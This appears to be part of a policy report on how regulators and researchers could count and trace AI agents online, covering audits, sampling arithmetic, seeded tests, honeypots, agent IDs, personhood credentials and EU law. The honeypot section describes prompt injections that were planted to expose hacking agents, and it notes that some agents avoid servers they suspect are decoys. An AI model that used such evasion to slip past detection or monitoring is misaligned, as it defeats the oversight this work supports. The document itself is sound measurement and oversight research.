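Web Bot Auth isn't a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group for it. The group had planned to submit specifications for final review by the end of April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blog post about the protocol. The first version the group adopted, dated 1 September, was still a working draft.

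Some companies already use the protocol. The same blog post reports that Cloudflare checks signatures in its firewall and bot management products, and Meunier and Major mention deployed software that still sends an older form of the signature information. It is unclear what share of agents' requests carry a signature. Cloudflare's rankings of verified bots can't be used to calculate this share because they leave out all other bots.

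A common worry is that the protocol could turn large infrastructure companies into gatekeepers. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major works at Google. If Cloudflare checks signatures for millions of websites, it can also decide which signed agents to let in, and a small developer might need its approval to reach much of the web. Cloudflare already blocks agents by default on some pages with advertisements.

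The reply is that the protocol itself works without a gatekeeper. Any operator can publish a key at its own address without permission, and any site can check signatures without going through Cloudflare or having dealt with the operator before.

This is a good technical answer, but it doesn't settle who will hold the power in practice. A valid signature from an unknown address gives a site no reason to trust the agent, and the draft deliberately leaves open how trust should develop. Someone has to track which addresses belong to well-behaved agents, and a small site will probably leave that to the company that already filters its traffic.

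That company's policy would also affect the count. If it lets signed agents through and blocks unsigned ones, more operators will sign their requests. If it blocks agents that declare themselves, operators have a reason to make them look human. Signed traffic could rise or fall sharply after the company changes a default, even if agent use stays the same.

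## What a measurement system for overseeing AI agents would need

Owners can turn off their agents' marks and signatures, so a regulator can't rely on these to count agents. It also needs more than a total. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight requires information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. Some harms become visible only across many cases. If a hiring agent is slightly biased, a single employer may never notice, but a comparison of many employers could reveal it. Other harms, such as a financial scam, may involve a single agent, and an investigator has to find out who runs it.

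| Question | Example of a useful answer | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| How much do agents do? | They run 2% of the accounts that posted in March | A random sample and known error rates |
| On whose behalf? | 500 owners run half of those accounts | Links between agents and owners |
| How is that changing? | The share rose by one point in a year | The same method in both years |
| Which agent caused an incident? | The one that sent a particular payment | An identifier and a log |

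A sample of a few thousand accounts can help estimate the share run by AI agents, but it will almost certainly not include the agent behind a particular fraud. A log that identifies that agent is little help in estimating how many others exist.

### Audits by outsiders

Twitter's staff reviewed about 9,000 random accounts a quarter, but nobody outside the company could check the result. Independent auditors could use the same method. The platform would first fix the list of accounts in the denominator, such as every account that posted in March. Auditors would pick accounts from the list with their own random numbers, so the platform couldn't influence the choice. Several reviewers would then independently judge each account, using private records such as login times, devices and the software that sent each post.

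If the true share is 2%, a sample of 3,000 accounts has a 95% margin of error of half a percentage point either way. Reviewing that many accounts is feasible. If three reviewers each spend ten minutes on every account, the review takes 1,500 hours in total, less than a year's work for one person.

The margin holds only if the reviewers are right. Mistaking one human in 200 for an agent would add about half a percentage point to the estimate. Reviewers may also miss agents that look human even in private records, such as a model that runs its owner's long-standing account. Auditors can measure some of these errors by mixing accounts of known origin into the sample without telling the reviewers which they are.

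Measuring change takes a larger sample. With 3,000 accounts in each of two years, the difference between the estimates has a margin of error of about three-quarters of a percentage point, so the audits could easily miss a rise from 2% to 2.5%. Reviewers' standards may also shift, as they did when Meta retrained its staff. To check for this, the second year's reviewers could also judge some of the first year's accounts from stored records.

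An audit shows outsiders the private records of people who never agreed to it. The auditors could work inside the platform's systems and take away only totals, but then other researchers couldn't examine the same accounts and dispute the labels.

### Reviewing more of the suspicious accounts

When agents are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on humans. A detector can help them use that time better, even if it's too inaccurate to produce a count itself. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and a detector gives 50,000 of them high scores. The auditors review 1,000 accounts from the high-scoring group and 2,000 from the rest:

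| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on the platform | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Accounts reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents found | 240 | 16 |
| Agents' share of the group | 24% | 0.8% |

To estimate the overall share, they weight each group by its size on the platform:

0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 0.8% = 1.2% + 0.76% = 1.96%

Simply dividing the 256 agents by the 3,000 accounts reviewed would give 8.5%, more than four times too high.

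The margin of error is now about 0.4 points. A simple random sample would need about 4,800 accounts to match it. A bad detector would reduce this gain in precision but wouldn't bias the estimate, because the auditors sample both groups at random and know their sizes.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring accounts. Each agent that reviewers find there represents 475 accounts on the platform, compared with 50 in the high-scoring group. If reviewers mistake ten low-scoring humans for agents, the estimate rises by almost half a percentage point. Reviewing only the high-scoring accounts would miss nearly two-fifths of the agents in this example.

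### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, researchers place known agents on a platform, with permission, and see how many its detection system finds. Suppose it catches 120 of 200. Its sensitivity is then 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67%. If reviewers have confirmed that the system detects agents amounting to 1.2% of accounts, as in the high-scoring group above, the true share is

1.2% / 0.60 = 2%

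or between 1.8% and 2.3% across the interval for the sensitivity. The 1.2% also comes from a sample, and allowing for that widens the range slightly, to 1.7–2.3%.

These ranges assume that the seeds resemble real agents. If the system catches only 30% of real agents because their operators work harder to hide them, the true share is 4%. An audit of low-scoring accounts can test this assumption. If the audit finds far more agents than the seeded test implies, the seeds were probably too easy to catch, or the reviewers are mistaking humans for agents.

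The seeds also need to come from different operators, unlike the Zurich team's 34 accounts on Reddit. Suppose ten teams each run 20 of the 200 seeds, and the correlation between the outcomes for one team's accounts is 0.3, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means the system catches all of them or none. The standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The 200 accounts then provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. The interval for the sensitivity widens to 42–75%, and the estimated share could be from 1.6% to 2.8%. Adding teams would narrow these ranges much more than adding accounts to each team.

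Platforms and moderators can agree to a test in advance, but consent from ordinary users is harder to get because a warning would change how they behave. The seeded accounts could stick to harmless subjects and avoid personal persuasion, and researchers could disclose them afterward, but people would still spend time talking to accounts they believed were human. Researchers also couldn't ethically seed a working scam, so they would partly have to guess how well a platform detects the most harmful agents.

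### Decoys for hostile agents

Decoy systems can attract some of the agents that researchers can't seed. These decoys, called honeypots, have no legitimate users, so any attempt to break in is suspicious. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one built for Palisade Research to look for AI agents that hack computers. The researchers set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses, used domain names that suggested sensitive government systems, and listed the servers on search engines popular with hackers.

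The servers' messages contained hidden instructions for language models, a technique known as prompt injection. One told the model to return a particular command before continuing its task. Ordinary scripts can't follow such an instruction, but a person could, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so the timing test can rule out people but not scripts.

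In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents. Reworr and Volkov thought a person was probably responding in one of the eight cases, because gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds. By December 2025, the dashboard on Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* site showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of which had also passed the timing test. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 operators.

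The denominator counts interactions, so the result does not mean that about one attack in a million comes from an agent. A single address accounted for 156,368 of those interactions. A script that guesses thousands of passwords adds far more to this total than an agent that enters a few well-chosen commands.

The honeypot's sensitivity is also unknown. It misses any agent that ignores injected instructions, and the timing test would miss an agent that reasons for ten seconds before each command. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, cites work in which attack agents skip servers they suspect are decoys. A fall in the count could therefore mean that there were fewer agents or that they had become more cautious.

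Newer decoys collect more information. *Say Shibboleth* describes AgentSnare, which adds fake files and services during an attack to keep the agent occupied, but AgentSnare doesn't identify the model. Another decoy, BlackSea, uses booby-trapped files to run code on the attacker's own machine, which a regulator could hardly do without legal authority. For measurement, decoys are probably most useful for attracting hostile agents that can be used to test other detectors.

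### Identifiers and registries

Tracing an incident to an agent requires a way to tell agents apart. Chan and colleagues propose that deployers, the companies that run agents for users, attach an identifier to an agent's outputs, such as a watermark in an image or a line in a web request. The identifier might show only that some agent was involved, or which one. It could also lead to an "agent card", a record of the agent's developer, user, tools and goals. If third parties reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could look up the identifier in the agent's transactions and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

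*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, even a single chat session, much as an ID can refer to one particular Boeing 747. According to the paper, IDs are most justified where a system can have a large effect on the world, such as by making payments or contacting people.

A registry of such IDs could also produce statistics, but it would need a rule for what counts as one agent. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an agent might split a harmful task among sub-agents it creates, and an ID could link their activities to the original agent. If the agent created 50 sub-agents, a registry might list one agent or 51. Without a fixed rule, a change in how developers build agents could look like a sudden increase in the number of agents.

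Getting all agents to carry IDs is harder. A service that deals only with agents can refuse any agent without an ID, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that this is more difficult for services that also deal with people and ordinary software. Attackers could also steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Web Bot Auth signatures could make an ID harder to forge but wouldn't force anyone to register. A voluntary registry would therefore give a minimum count and probably miss most of the agents that investigators were looking for.

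### Usage data from developers

AI companies could publish totals from their own records. A company that runs agents for its users can see the agents' inputs and outputs, so it wouldn't have to detect them and could report how many posted to social media or opened web pages each month.

Such records could also test a platform's detector without anyone having to place seeds. Suppose a company's logs show that its agents published a million posts on a platform in a month, and the platform identified 300,000 of them as automated. The platform's sensitivity to this company's agents is then 30%.

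This works only if the company's own software does the posting. If a customer's program requests text from a model and posts it separately, the company may not know where the text went. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers. Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. That reason applies less to social media, where an account can pass as a person without the most capable model, as accounts in the fox8 network did with a chatbot from early 2023.

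For agents that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could spot large deployments by how much computing power they use. Accounts that post a few short messages a day might use too little to stand out.

Privacy is a serious objection to detailed logs. If agents handle someone's email, shopping and travel, their logs record that person's life, and a government could use them for surveillance. Some business customers already pay for services that don't keep logs. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each party the least detail it needs, with identifiable records available only for a compelling reason. Totals are enough to follow a trend, and investigators need names only when something has gone wrong. But someone would still have to audit the totals, since companies may want to overstate usage to investors and understate misuse to regulators.

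### Credentials for people

Another approach is to certify people instead of detecting agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that proves its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government office, checks the person offline and gives each person at most one credential. When the holder joins a website, their device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have a valid credential without showing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, which it can recognize if the same person signs up again. Because the pseudonyms differ, the credential can't be used to link a person's accounts across sites, even if the sites cooperate with the issuer.

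Credentials would be better for limiting fleets of accounts than for counting agents. On Moltbook, about 17,000 owners had registered 1.5 million agents, and credentials could have shown which agents shared an owner without naming anyone. But a person could use a credential to open an account and then let a model run it, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a website might have difficulty noticing this. Accounts without a credential aren't necessarily agents either, because some will belong to people who couldn't get one or didn't want one.

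Credentials could exclude many people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They argue that credentials from several kinds of issuer could eventually give some of these people better access, and that exclusion is less likely if credentials are optional.

However, an optional credential can become hard to refuse. Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy owners to verify their agents voluntarily, which would make unverified agents look suspicious. The same logic applies to people, and Adler and colleagues recognize that others might dismiss what unverified people say. Hostile governments could also deny credentials to dissidents.

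The cryptography only partly protects users' privacy, because websites can still track people by other means. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. Limiting fraud might justify these risks, but counting agents alone would not. An audit needs the private records of only a few thousand accounts, whereas a credential system requires every user to obtain a credential.

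### What the law provides

Outside auditors need a legal right to private data, and the EU has gone furthest in creating one. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives researchers access to public data and lets those vetted by a national regulator request internal data too. Applicants for internal data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). They can request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. Researchers who only wanted to count agents would therefore have to explain how their results bear on such a risk.

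So far, this has produced no audits. The application system opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS told a conference in September that none had been approved.

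In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team describes waiting about 80 working days for an answer to its application, which failed on five of seven criteria, including independence and data security. Two members had taken part in a pilot project for the procedure, so inexperience probably wasn't the only problem. Comparing several platforms would be slower still, since researchers have to apply separately for each one.

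The EU has made more progress on public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms of service barred researchers from collecting public data independently (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Eunews (2025) puts this part of the fine at €40 million.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop prohibiting them from scraping it. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient. The US government says it will support Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs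 Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Even if X carries out the plan in full, public data won't include the login and device records that reviewers need.

Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the three services must comply with the DSA's strictest rules by January 2027. Researchers could then ask Reddit for internal data on how well it detects LLM-driven accounts. They might also get some usage data from ChatGPT's developer, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, which may limit what they can request.

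Outside the EU, researchers depend more on what companies choose to offer. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Disclosure laws could increase the number of declared agents. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. When adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers have since amended the timetable, so some systems may have longer to comply. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to report how many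 agents they run, and outsiders can't count notices shown in private chats.

The US has no general federal law of this kind. Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an account where all or nearly all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person, so an account whose owner approves every post might not qualify. A federal disclosure bill introduced in 2023 had not become law when Adler and colleagues wrote in August 2024. They point out that such laws require people to disclose that they used a bot, but not who they are.

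In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorization standards to software agents. Applying them could help organisations establish which agent did what in their own systems. But NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so they wouldn't create a complete registry of agents.

### A minimum reporting standard

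Adler and colleagues called for standard methods of measuring fake accounts on social media. Platforms and researchers could agree on what to report before they agree on a method. A published share of agents should come with at least the following:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as an agent, how much human direction is allowed, and the instructions given to reviewers |
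| Denominator | The unit, the population and its size |
| Sampling | How many cases were examined, who chose them and how the groups were weighted |
| Error rates | How many known agents and known humans the method judged correctly, and where those test cases came from |
| Date | When the data was collected and which version of the detector was used |
| Revisions | What changed since the last report, with old and new figures for the same period |

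Cresci and colleagues recommend that definitions use scores for degrees of automation instead of yes/no labels. They also advise researchers to discuss how other definitions would affect their results. For example, a platform could publish one figure for accounts that a model runs alone and another that also includes accounts whose owners approve each post.

Auditors should publish error rates as counts, because a percentage alone doesn't show how small the test was. Suppose the auditors who estimated a share of 1.96% also gave their reviewers 500 known humans, and the reviewers labelled all of them correctly. The auditors could truthfully report a false positive rate of 0%, but with only 500 test cases, the real rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which would account for nearly a third of the estimated share.

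None of the items in the table requires a platform to reveal its detector's features, which it has good reason to keep secret. Platforms may still object that publishing the items would help operators avoid detection. Knowing that a detector misses 40% of agents might encourage some operators, but it wouldn't show them how to evade it. Reviewers' instructions are more sensitive because they describe the signs that identify an agent. A platform could publish its definition and examples of borderline cases, and show the full instructions only to its auditors.
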